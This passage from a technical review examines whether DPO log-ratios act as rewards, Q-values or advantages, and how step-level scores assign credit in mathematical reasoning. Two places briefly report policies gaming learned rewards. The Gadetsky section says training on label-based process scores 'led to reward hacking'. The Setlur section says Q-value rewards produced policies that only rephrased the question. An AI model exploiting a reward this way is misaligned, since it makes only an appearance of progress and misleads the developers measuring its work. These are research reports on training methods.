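In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) build an implicit process reward model without step labels. They train a language model so that its log-ratio predicts whether a whole response is correct, then use the log-ratios of the individual steps as step scores.

Let r(y) be the log-ratio of a complete response, beta × log(p(y) / ref(y)), and let q(prefix) be the sum of the token log-ratios up to some step. Their main proposition is

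q(prefix) = beta × log( the reference model's average of exp(r(y) / beta) )

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might continue the prefix. The proof takes two lines:

exp(r(y) / beta) = p(prefix) / ref(prefix) × p(rest given prefix) / ref(rest given prefix)

average over the reference model's continuations = p(prefix) / ref(prefix) × sum of p(rest given prefix) = p(prefix) / ref(prefix)

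The last equality holds because p's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by beta gives q(prefix).

The proof holds for any two language models, provided the reference model gives some probability to everything the other can write. It doesn't depend on training, correct answers or human preferences. If p were a model trained to talk like a pirate, q would be an exponential average of how pirate-like the finished response will be, as scored by p. Yuan and colleagues describe q as an exact Q-value, but it is a Q-value for the model's own score, which may or may not reflect correctness.

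It also isn't a plain average. In the two-token example with beta = 1, the best policy's log-ratios are 0.760 for *ac* and −1.240 for *ad*, both measured from the value at the start. After *a*, there are three ways to summarise them:

| Summary of the two endings after *a* | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.240 |
| Exponential average, which is q | 0.194 |
| Best case | 0.760 |

A second proposition states that q always lies between the plain average and the best case. With the response scores held fixed, q approaches the average as beta becomes very large and the best case as beta approaches zero. Yuan and colleagues identify the average with perfectly learned soft labels and the best case with perfectly learned hard labels. They argue that soft labels underestimate a step and hard labels overestimate it, so a score in between may be more accurate.

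That argument has two weaknesses. A soft label is an unbiased estimate of the completer's own success rate, and it underestimates a step only relative to a better policy. The limits also require the response scores to stay the same while beta changes, but the scores contain beta. For a given pair of models, doubling beta doubles r, q, the plain average and the best case, so q keeps the same relative position between the average and the best case. That position depends on how much the raw log-ratios vary between continuations, which training at a different beta may change.

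The experiments used a beta of 0.05, which is small enough for a few high-scoring continuations to dominate q. For example, if 1% of the continuations from a prefix score 0.5 and the rest score −0.5, the plain average is −0.49 but q is 0.27. Nikulkov's prefix scores are meant to estimate the plain average.

The process reward for a single step is the change in q, so it is an advantage. Yuan and colleagues note that concurrent work on process advantage verifiers also argues for using advantages as step rewards.

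### What the implicit scores achieved

Yuan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model write eight responses to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. They graded only the final answers, then trained copies of the same model with four different losses. Three of these, DPO, KTO and NCA, come from preference training. The fourth, cross-entropy, treats logistic(r) as the probability that a response is correct, so it does not require pairs of responses.

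They tested the copies by selecting among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solutions came from three generators, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which solved 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the problems without selection. Each solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. The DPO version reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a version of Math-Shepherd that the researchers trained on the same problems and responses. Because Math-Shepherd uses many continuations, collecting its data and training it took about 39 times as much computation as for the cross-entropy model, which scored 48.4%.

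Further training the DPO version on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help. Average accuracy over the nine tests was 50.1% with the labels and 50.4% without. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that a better training method might have made use of them. The labels also came from the outcomes of sampled solutions, so they may have contained little new information for a model already trained on outcomes. Human judgements of each step would be a better test of whether step labels help.

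Two other results bear directly on whether the score works because it is a Q-value.

The reference model was barely necessary. Scoring steps by the DPO model's log-probabilities alone lowered accuracy by about one point with the Mistral generator but raised it by 2.4 points with 16 solutions from the largest Llama. Leaving the reference model out of training as well gave an average of 50.3%. Yuan and colleagues note that their proposition still holds if the reference model gives every token the same probability, but the average is then over continuations made of random tokens, almost all of them gibberish. The missing term is also the same only for texts of equal length, so it doesn't fully cancel when steps differ in length. Since the score works about equally well whether the supposed continuation policy is a capable chat model or a generator of random tokens, its accuracy probably doesn't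 come from forecasting what that policy will do.

An untrained copy of the Llama model reached 45.8% by scoring steps with its own log-probabilities. Part of the signal therefore comes from how probable each step is under the model.

The second result is that the best scorers were poor at solving problems themselves.

| Training loss | Average accuracy when selecting solutions | Accuracy when solving problems |
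|---|---|---|
| None (original model, log-probabilities only) | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

The DPO version's accuracy was 25.8%, down from the reference model's 45.2%, which shouldn't happen if the log-ratios were accurate advantages for getting the right answer. The trained model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability times exp(r / beta), so a score that put correct responses above incorrect ones would make the model more accurate than its reference. Assuming that both accuracies reflect ordinary sampling, exp(r / beta) must average higher over the reference model's incorrect responses (74.2 / 54.8 = 1.35) than over its correct ones (25.8 / 45.2 = 0.57).

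It can still choose well among 64 solutions, because an exponential average may depend mostly on rare responses with extremely high scores, and a small sample from another model will usually miss them. But q is also an exponential average, and the proposition guarantees that q reflects those rare, overrated endings, so the scores probably select good solutions despite this property.

The implicit scores are also weak at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested EurusPRM, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained with this approach, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench. In more than 40% of responses, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer. Some models trained on step labels, including Math-Shepherd's own model, showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to log-ratio scores.

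### Learning from a language model's own judgement

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) scores possible positions of the first error in a solution without using step labels or known answers. The method inserts a plus sign after each step before the proposed error and a minus sign after the error itself, then adds up the log-probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to those signs. A high total means that the proposed position is plausible according to the model.

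The program joins several marked solutions into one text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to propose the error positions with the highest joint total. The total can also be high simply because every solution has its error marked at the same position, so the researchers had to add a correction.

Like a model trained on human labels, this model predicts a judgement of correctness, but the judge is the language model itself. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as both judge and starting point, the average ProcessBench score was 48.4, against 37.2 when the same judge assessed each solution separately. Zhang and colleagues got 40.1 from sampled continuations and 56.5 from human labels, although their models were half the size.

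In best-of-8 selection, the models performed almost equally well. The unsupervised model averaged 60.1%, while nine supervised models, including two implicit ones, ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. The nine included Zhang's 7-billion-parameter model, which scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. Success at picking answers is therefore poor evidence of which quantity a model has learned. Which method of combining scores works best isn't reliable evidence either, because the last step's score worked marginally better than the product for the unsupervised model, even though its training concerned correctness.

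Gadetsky and colleagues also used the scores as rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on them averaged four points higher on three benchmarks than one rewarded for correct final answers. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on the unsupervised scores ran to completion, whereas a process reward model trained on human labels for the same solutions led to reward hacking within 50 updates. With a general 7-billion-parameter model, both kinds of score eventually led to reward hacking. The researchers investigated why the unsupervised scores were more robust but haven't fully explained it.

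## Do implicit rewards behave as the theory says?

Implicit rewards behave only partly as the theory says. If DPO training found the best policy for the annotators' reward, log-ratios would rank the answers to a prompt exactly as that reward does, and each token's log-ratio would be its soft advantage. In practice, log-ratios usually rank whole responses less accurately than explicit reward models do, and they depend heavily on wording. There is much less evidence about single tokens, and some of it comes from only a few examples.

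### Same data, different accuracy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported early signs that DPO policies handle unfamiliar data about as well as policies trained on an explicit reward, and called for a fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models. They trained both from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one of three preference datasets each time. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two performed about equally, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, though the implicit models' accuracy there was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

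Lin and colleagues also used a 2-billion-parameter model to test unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. In one test, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both. Developers who use a score to label a policy's latest output will always be scoring new responses, so they tested that use too. After two more rounds of DPO on freshly labelled responses, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

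In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting model, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so only the formula for the score differed. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden representation of the finished text, the list of numbers the network produces after processing it. The implicit model uses the log-ratio.

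The main experiment used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three runs per model gave 18 comparisons on each test set. Both kinds of model ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, so how well they fit the training data can't explain a difference on new text. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate both responses in each test pair to change the wording but not the meaning. They used mathematics and code to change the subject. In the table, a tie is a difference of at most one percentage point.

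| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit won | Tied | Implicit won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22% | 0% | 78% |
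| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 28% | 72% |

Each test set had only 200 pairs, so one percentage point is two pairs, and a win on a single test set is weak evidence. The gaps of more than ten points on original and paraphrased chat are much harder to attribute to chance, as is the gap in the opposite direction on RewardBench mathematics.

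The researchers then trained both kinds of model on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. Both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Implicit models trained on chat had done better on this test, scoring 73.7%. Razin and colleagues count the test as a change of subject for the chat-trained models and a change of wording for the mathematics-trained ones. Sensitivity to wording can explain the 51.5% but not the higher score after chat training, and the researchers do not explain the advantage of implicit models on new subjects.

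On familiar data, Lin's implicit and explicit models did equally well, but Razin's implicit models did worse every time. The small training set might be the reason, but Nikulkov also found a gap with about 72,000 training pairs. On held-out pairs, Nikulkov's implicit models picked the preferred response 78% to 84% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for ordinary explicit models. The gap was 5.7 points for the smallest language model and 10.9 for the largest. Between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the explicit models kept improving, while the implicit ones stayed at about 83%. A larger network can represent the best policy more closely, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause of the gap.

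### Why wording matters

In theory, two equally good answers to a prompt should have the same log-ratio, however they are phrased. An unusual wording is improbable under both the trained model and the reference model, so dividing one probability by the other cancels its effect.

To see why training doesn't achieve this, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on one pair changes the score of some other text. They simplified the problem by freezing the hidden representations and training only the last layer. For an explicit model, a small step gives

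change in score = step size × (similarity to the preferred response − similarity to the rejected response)

Similarity here is the inner product of two hidden representations, and the step size shrinks as the model fits the pair. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. So if an annotator prefers "yes" to "no", the score of "certainly" also rises, even if the word never appears in the training data.

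For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the texts contain. Suppose responses are one token long and the annotator again prefers "yes" to "no". The training step raises the logit of "yes", lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. The table shows how much the log-probabilities change per unit of change in the logits.

| Token | Probability before the step | Change in log-probability |
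|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.9 |
| no | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| sure | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" change only because all the probabilities must add up to 1, and they change equally, so the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting an implicit model scores exactly 50% on pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

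With longer responses, accuracy can fall below 50%. Training changes a new response's implicit score by a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in the training text. Pairs with the same token have a positive coefficient. Pairs with different tokens can have a negative one, especially when each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the score of another response that means the same thing.

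An experiment with very uniform data produced this reversal. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses always agreed. The researchers wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". This time they trained every layer, then tested the models on rewordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Both kinds of model ranked all the original pairs correctly, but on the reworded pairs the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models about 2%.

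The test with four phrasings per side is an extreme case. On paraphrased chat, the implicit models stayed above 50% but still did worse than the explicit ones. This gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from the implicit score, and when they computed the explicit score from the representations of all the tokens instead of the last one. They also trained models to answer whether a response was good, using the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. These models ranked 66.7% of the paraphrased chat pairs correctly, close to the ordinary explicit models. Their score is also a token probability, so the implicit models' weakness seems to come specifically from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

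Here the comparisons don't cover the responses the model will later score, although the theory assumes they do. When the data contain few phrasings, the log-ratio can imply opposite rewards for "yes" and "certainly", although no annotator would treat them as opposites.

### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. Raising a response's log-ratio also makes the model more likely to write that response, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one.

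Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks, most of them probably unfamiliar to it, with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid ordering of the points as the rejected one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones. The implicit models never produced a correct route when prompted to write one for each training and test network.

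So an implicit model can learn to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to write them. A theorem in the same paper generalizes this. For the log-ratio of every correct response to exceed that of every incorrect response by a margin delta, the model's total probability of answering correctly needs to grow by a factor of at most exp(delta / beta). If the reference model almost never answers correctly, the trained model may still almost never do so.

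The experiment used a beta of 0.01, so a margin of 0.01 makes that factor 2.7, but a margin of 1 makes it exp(100), a number with 44 digits. If the margin holds for every possible response, the odds of a correct answer must grow by at least the same factor. A model with a margin of 1 everywhere would therefore write correct routes nearly all the time, unless the reference model gave them an astronomically small probability.

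So either the margins in this experiment were tiny or the log-ratio was too high for many responses outside the test pairs. The second seems more likely, because every response in the data was an ordering of the network's points, while the model could write anything. The mathematics scorers that Yuan and colleagues trained with DPO similarly selected solutions well but solved fewer problems than the model they started from. Accuracy on pairs measures how well the log-ratio ranks the kinds of response in the test, so high accuracy doesn't establish that the log-ratio is the right reward for everything the policy might write.

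### When the reference model favours the wrong response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study what happens when the reference model strongly prefers the response that annotators reject. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy on a learned reward with a KL penalty. For the best policy under that penalty,

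log(p*(preferred) / p*(rejected)) = log(ref(preferred) / ref(rejected)) + reward difference / beta

Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one, the preferred response's reward is 0.5 higher, and beta is 0.1. The right-hand side is −6.9 + 5 = −1.9, so the best policy is still almost seven times more likely to write the rejected response, even though the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474.

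DPO and RLHF can have the same objective even when the best policy favours a response that people reject. Yang and colleagues conclude otherwise, but the derivation of DPO uses only the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the example, exactly the reward difference. As they acknowledge, RLHF with the same penalty also leads to a policy that favours the rejected response. The example does show that a lower DPO loss doesn't prove that the model now favours the better response.

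It also rules out using the trained model's probability in place of its log-ratio, because the rejected response has the higher probability even though the preferred one has the higher log-ratio. A poor reference model is therefore a serious problem for anyone who drops the reference term, more so than for anyone who keeps it.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the most likely response under the best policy is the one with the highest sum of the reward and beta times the reference model's log-probability. They then took models trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and generated summaries with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely ones. Keeping five texts instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10% to 15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win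 rate. The initial gain fits the theory, but beam search can also improve the output of an ordinary language model, so the gain is weak evidence that the probabilities encode the annotators' reward.

### Do token scores find the decisive words?

A token's log-ratio should be positive when the token improves the response's prospects and negative when it harms them. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a post about a job offer. They took a correct summary that mentioned a salary of 38k and an "entry level position", and changed these to 250k and a "management position". They then coloured each token by its log-ratio under a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Both errors stood out, and the colours changed little elsewhere. The preference data compared only whole summaries, yet the model had apparently learned which words were wrong.

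The example is encouraging, but the researchers describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study. They inserted conspicuous errors and judged the result by eye. Without a count over many summaries, we can't tell how often the lowest log-ratio falls on an error, or how often a harmless word gets one just as low.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, reached a less favourable conclusion from a similar picture. Their prompt was to put five numbers in descending order and give the first. After ordinary DPO, the log-ratios were nearly uniform across the tokens of both responses. Some wrong tokens, such as "13", scored lower, but the log-ratios did not reflect subtler differences. A model trained with their method gave higher scores to phrases such as "descending order".

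This is also a single pair, and uniform scores aren't necessarily wrong. No probability can exceed 1, so a token's log-ratio can't exceed −beta × log ref(token). If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the highest possible log-ratio is about 0.01 × beta. This limit is consistent with the theory, since choosing a token that was already almost certain barely improves the expected reward. A reference model may well give the phrase "descending order" a high probability in an answer to a prompt that contains it. The phrase's exact advantage would then be close to zero, even if the phrase were important to the meaning of the response, and a high score for it would depart from the theory.

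Nikulkov's measurements give broader but indirect evidence. For the implicit model based on Llama, the mean squared change in the running total at each token was about 0.02, while the mean squared difference between the running total and the final score was 56.7. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go up or down, a response would need around 5,000 tokens to produce that difference. Unless the responses were that long, the changes within a response must have tended to go in the same direction. The fall in likelihood that DPO training usually causes could explain this pattern, but a few decisive words could not. Part of a response's total may therefore simply reflect its length.

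Even using only the first half of each response, the implicit models in the same comparison picked the preferred one 74% to 80% of the time, far more often than ordinary reward models did. One would expect this if the running total is a Q-value minus the value at the start. But one would also expect it if the score mostly adds up small preferences for certain words and phrases, since about half of those would already have appeared. The trouble with paraphrases makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

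### Scores that move during training

The derivation applies to a policy that has finished training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, compared the fifth of tokens with the largest log-ratios in absolute value early and late in DPO training, and found an overlap of 56%. Two random selections would overlap by about 20%, so much of the early ranking survives, but a developer who selects important tokens early will include many that later drop out of the top fifth.

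The assumption at fault here is that the policy is optimal. Partway through training, the reward that the log-ratios imply is still changing.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each token's log-ratio varied over the second half of training. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. Part of the correlation probably follows from the limit on the log-ratio, which allows little variation when the reference model is almost certain of the next token. The relationship was weaker among tokens with large log-ratios, so uncertainty alone doesn't identify which high scores to distrust.

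Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found log-ratios can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. They attribute this to the early stage of training, because the token rankings gradually approach those of the final model. But the rankings from any training run must match the final ones by the end, so these measurements only track stability, and a model could settle on the wrong tokens.

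Their training results are somewhat better evidence that the scores contain useful information. A small network computed each token's weight in the DPO loss from the size of the token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 36.2% for ordinary DPO, 38.3% with weights fixed early in training, and 43.3% with weights that kept changing. On the MT-Bench benchmark, however, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Neither result tests whether the sign of the log-ratio is right, because the weights use only its size.

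The sign of a token's log-ratio matters because different methods rely on different interpretations of it. *TLRS-DPO* penalises tokens in rejected responses when their log-ratios are unusually high, on the grounds that the policy has become too confident in bad text. Under the theory, a high log-ratio in a rejected response marks a good choice in a response that was worse overall. A solution with one wrong step may contain many such choices. Better benchmark results after applying the penalty can't show which interpretation is correct for a given token.

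Better data may help more than reinterpreting the scores. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite only the undesirable parts of each rejected response, then used the result as the preferred response. The two responses then differ mainly in the words that matter, so comparing them constrains those words' scores more directly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on these pairs averaged 63.4% accuracy on four question-answering tests, compared with 61.3% after training on the original pairs. Giving extra weight to the words that differed raised the average to 65.1%. These results fit the view that poor coverage makes token scores vague, although GPT-4's rewrites may also have been better examples to learn from.

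### What a direct test would require

None of these token studies compares log-ratios with advantages estimated by sampling. To make that comparison, the reference model would complete the text many times from just before a token and many times from just after it. Each set of completions would give an estimate of the soft value at that point, and the difference between the two estimates would be an estimate of the token's soft advantage. The estimates for many tokens could then be correlated with the log-ratios.

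The scores of the finished responses would have to come from outside the model, for example from checking the final answers to math problems. If they came from the model's own log-ratios for whole responses, the identity that Yuan and colleagues proved would guarantee agreement, whether or not the token scores were right.

Sampling also becomes unreliable when beta is small, because a few high scores then dominate the soft value. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and beta is 0.1. The estimated soft value is 0 if all 1,000 sampled continuations fail, but 0.31 if one succeeds. Tokens from which the reference model succeeds fairly often would be the practical place to start, but a mistake there is also least likely to decide the outcome.

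## Which quantity helps training assign credit?

The advantage is the safest of the three quantities to use as a per-step reward. Replacing the original rewards with the advantages of any policy leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas replacing them with Q-values can make a worse policy score higher. But training on final outcomes alone already credits each token, on average, according to its advantage. Scoring every step therefore helps mainly by making that credit less noisy, or by rewarding useful steps that the policy can't yet turn into a correct answer.

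### Adding up advantages and Q-values

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the result about advantages. Let m be any fixed policy, good or bad, and give each step a reward equal to its advantage under m. Along a response, the intermediate values cancel and these rewards add up to the return minus V(prompt), where V is the value if m continues. Averaging over the responses that some policy p writes gives

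p's average total of m's advantages = p's average return − m's average return

This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. The last term doesn't depend on p, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return. The lemma also holds in random environments, because the randomness in each transition averages to zero. Using m's advantages as rewards amounts to potential-based shaping with m's value as the potential.

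Q-values don't cancel in this way. In the counterexample from Jia and colleagues, relabelled here, a policy first chooses plan 1 or plan 2, then carries it out carefully or carelessly. Only the second step earns a reward. The policy m chooses plan 1 and is careless with either plan, so under m, plan 1 has a Q-value of 0 and plan 2 has a Q-value of 1/2.

| Response | Return | Sum of Q-values under m | Sum of advantages under m |
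|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Plan 1, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Plan 2, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Plan 2, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses plan 2 and earns 2/3, although it could have earned 1. Plan 2 has the larger sum because the half point that even careless work earns counts twice, once in each step's Q-value.

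The developer still has to add up the advantages, because plan 2 has the higher advantage under m at the first step. An agent that always took the step with the highest advantage would therefore also choose wrongly. Knox and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the agent acts on the highest score without looking ahead, but this requires the optimal advantage, which is 0 for plan 1 and −1/3 for plan 2.

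The guarantee also weakens when a network only approximates the advantages. Jia and colleagues show that the lost return is at most 2H × sqrt(C × mean squared error), plus any shortfall in the training itself. H is the number of steps, and C measures how poorly the data cover the steps that a policy might take. With 100 steps and the best possible coverage (C = 1), a root-mean-square error of 0.001 per step allows a loss of up to 0.2.

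### Outcome labels and step labels

Jia and colleagues also ask how much a learner loses if it sees only the total reward of each response in a fixed dataset. Their program fits a reward to every step so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals, then hands these step rewards to a standard learning algorithm. At a given confidence level, the error in the estimated return of a new policy is at most proportional to

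H^1.5 × sqrt(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of responses)

Here C is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the policy that generated the data to reach a state and take a particular action there. In the worst case, learning from true step rewards also takes data proportional to C. Learning from outcome labels therefore takes about as much data as learning from step rewards, apart from powers of H.

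This is surprising because the total is still right if the fitted reward is 5 too high at one step and 5 too low at another. But when many openings lead to the same state and many endings follow it, the data contain different combinations of opening and ending, and errors that cancel in one combination make the total wrong in another.

In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues remark that for tokens, the coverage condition is essentially a condition on whole responses, since the last state contains the entire response. Suppose the policy that produced the data chooses at random between two options 20 times, and the new policy always takes the first option. C is 4 if the state records only the latest choice, but about a million if it records every choice, as text does. The bound therefore guarantees very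 little once a policy has moved far from the data, whichever labels the developer uses.

In the theorem, the step labels are the rewards that sum to the total. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, those labels are 0 until the last step and give no information beyond the outcome. A human label marking the first mistake gives a different kind of information, which the theorem doesn't compare with outcomes.

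Outcome labels can be much worse than step rewards when the learner has to explore. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, d, when learning from outcomes, but only as d² when learning from step rewards. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when coverage is good, and a simpler version for deterministic environments.

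### The credit that outcomes already provide

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common group-based algorithm for training on checked answers, takes each response's score, subtracts the mean score of several responses to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the resulting credit. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) criticizes such training for not distinguishing between the steps of a response and for learning nothing from a group in which every response fails.

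Despite the first weakness, training still favours the tokens that could come next in the order of their advantages. In the two-token example, the reference model's mean reward is 1, so before the division *ac* gets a credit of +1 and *ad* gets −1. The token *a* therefore receives +1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages to its advantage of 0. The token *c* after *a* always receives +1, which is its advantage. More generally, a token's average credit is its Q-value minus the value of the prompt. The amount subtracted is the same for every token that could have come next, so ranking those tokens by average credit gives the same order as ranking them by advantage.

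That is only true on average. If one token in a 500-token response decides the outcome, the other 499 get the same credit or blame, and these errors cancel only over many responses. The second weakness also slows learning on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one.

### Progress under a different policy

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step scores should measure progress, meaning advantage. It begins with a beam search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest step scores. In its example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from another position raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q-value can still favour the first step. If the first step takes the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second takes it from 0.30 to 0.50, the first has the higher Q-value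 only because it started from a better position.

Keeping the first step would be right if the policy were about to finish both solutions without further guidance, since 0.55 is the better chance. The argument for the advantage is about exploration. More search will follow, and a program that keeps only a few partial solutions may discard a promising route too early. Setlur and colleagues accept that the problem disappears if the program can keep everything, and they combine both quantities:

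score = Q-value under the policy + alpha × advantage under a prover

The prover is a second policy, and its advantage is how much adding the step changes its chance of finishing the solution correctly. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict this change. In reinforcement learning, the combined score determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each step.

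If the prover and the policy are the same, the score is (1 + alpha) × Q − alpha × V. V is the same for every step available at that point, and the probabilities of those steps sum to 1, so the V term adds nothing to the gradient on average. That leaves the usual gradient from outcomes multiplied by 1 + alpha, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

A different prover helps only if its advantages distinguish good steps from bad ones. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. One way to build a prover is to let a policy make K attempts and keep the best. If the answer check is perfect, this prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table shows how much that chance differs after two different steps.

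| Chance of success after each step, one attempt | Gap, K = 1 | Gap, K = 4 | Gap, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

Extra attempts magnify the difference on a hard problem but erase it on an easier one. Setlur and colleagues prove that the policy's guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. The guarantee doesn't require a strong prover, so even one weaker than the policy can help.

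Jia and colleagues offer their theorem as a guarantee for this approach, but it concerns the sum of the advantages along a response. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own prover advantage. If they added the advantages of later steps, the total would be the later return minus the prover's value at that point, and the prover would cancel out of the average gradient, as V did.

Leaving out later advantages thus allows the prover to help training, but also to mislead it. In the two-plan task, suppose the policy is already careful with both plans and the prover is m. Plan 1 then scores 1 and plan 2 scores 2/3 + alpha/2, so if alpha is above 2/3, training pushes the policy towards plan 2, which is the worse plan.

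### Results for process advantage verifiers

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues ran experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on the MATH problems. Beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. They reported the saving in computation inconsistently, as 1.5 to 5 times in the summary and 5 to 10 times in the results.

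That comparison changes both the search method and the score, so comparing the combined score with a beam search that used only Q-values is a better test of the quantity. The combined score was about eight times more efficient than that search. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model gained most from the 9-billion-parameter prover.

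In reinforcement learning, the combined score raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Both finished more than 7% ahead of models trained on outcomes alone, and reached those models' accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. The policies surpassed their provers within a few updates, but the frozen verifiers continued to help. Training on Q-values from a strong prover produced policies that only rephrased the question, because even useless steps have high Q-values under such a prover.

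Setlur and colleagues note that before their work, automatically labelled process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. Later work has found gains without a second policy, either by using log-ratios as token rewards or by estimating the policy's own values more accurately.

### Log-ratios as token rewards

Reinforced token optimization, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses PPO to train a policy with the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model as token rewards. In theory, this should achieve little, because with the same reference model and KL penalty as DPO, the best policy for those rewards is the DPO-trained model itself. Any improvement has to come from something this argument doesn't cover, such as a weaker penalty or training on fresh responses.

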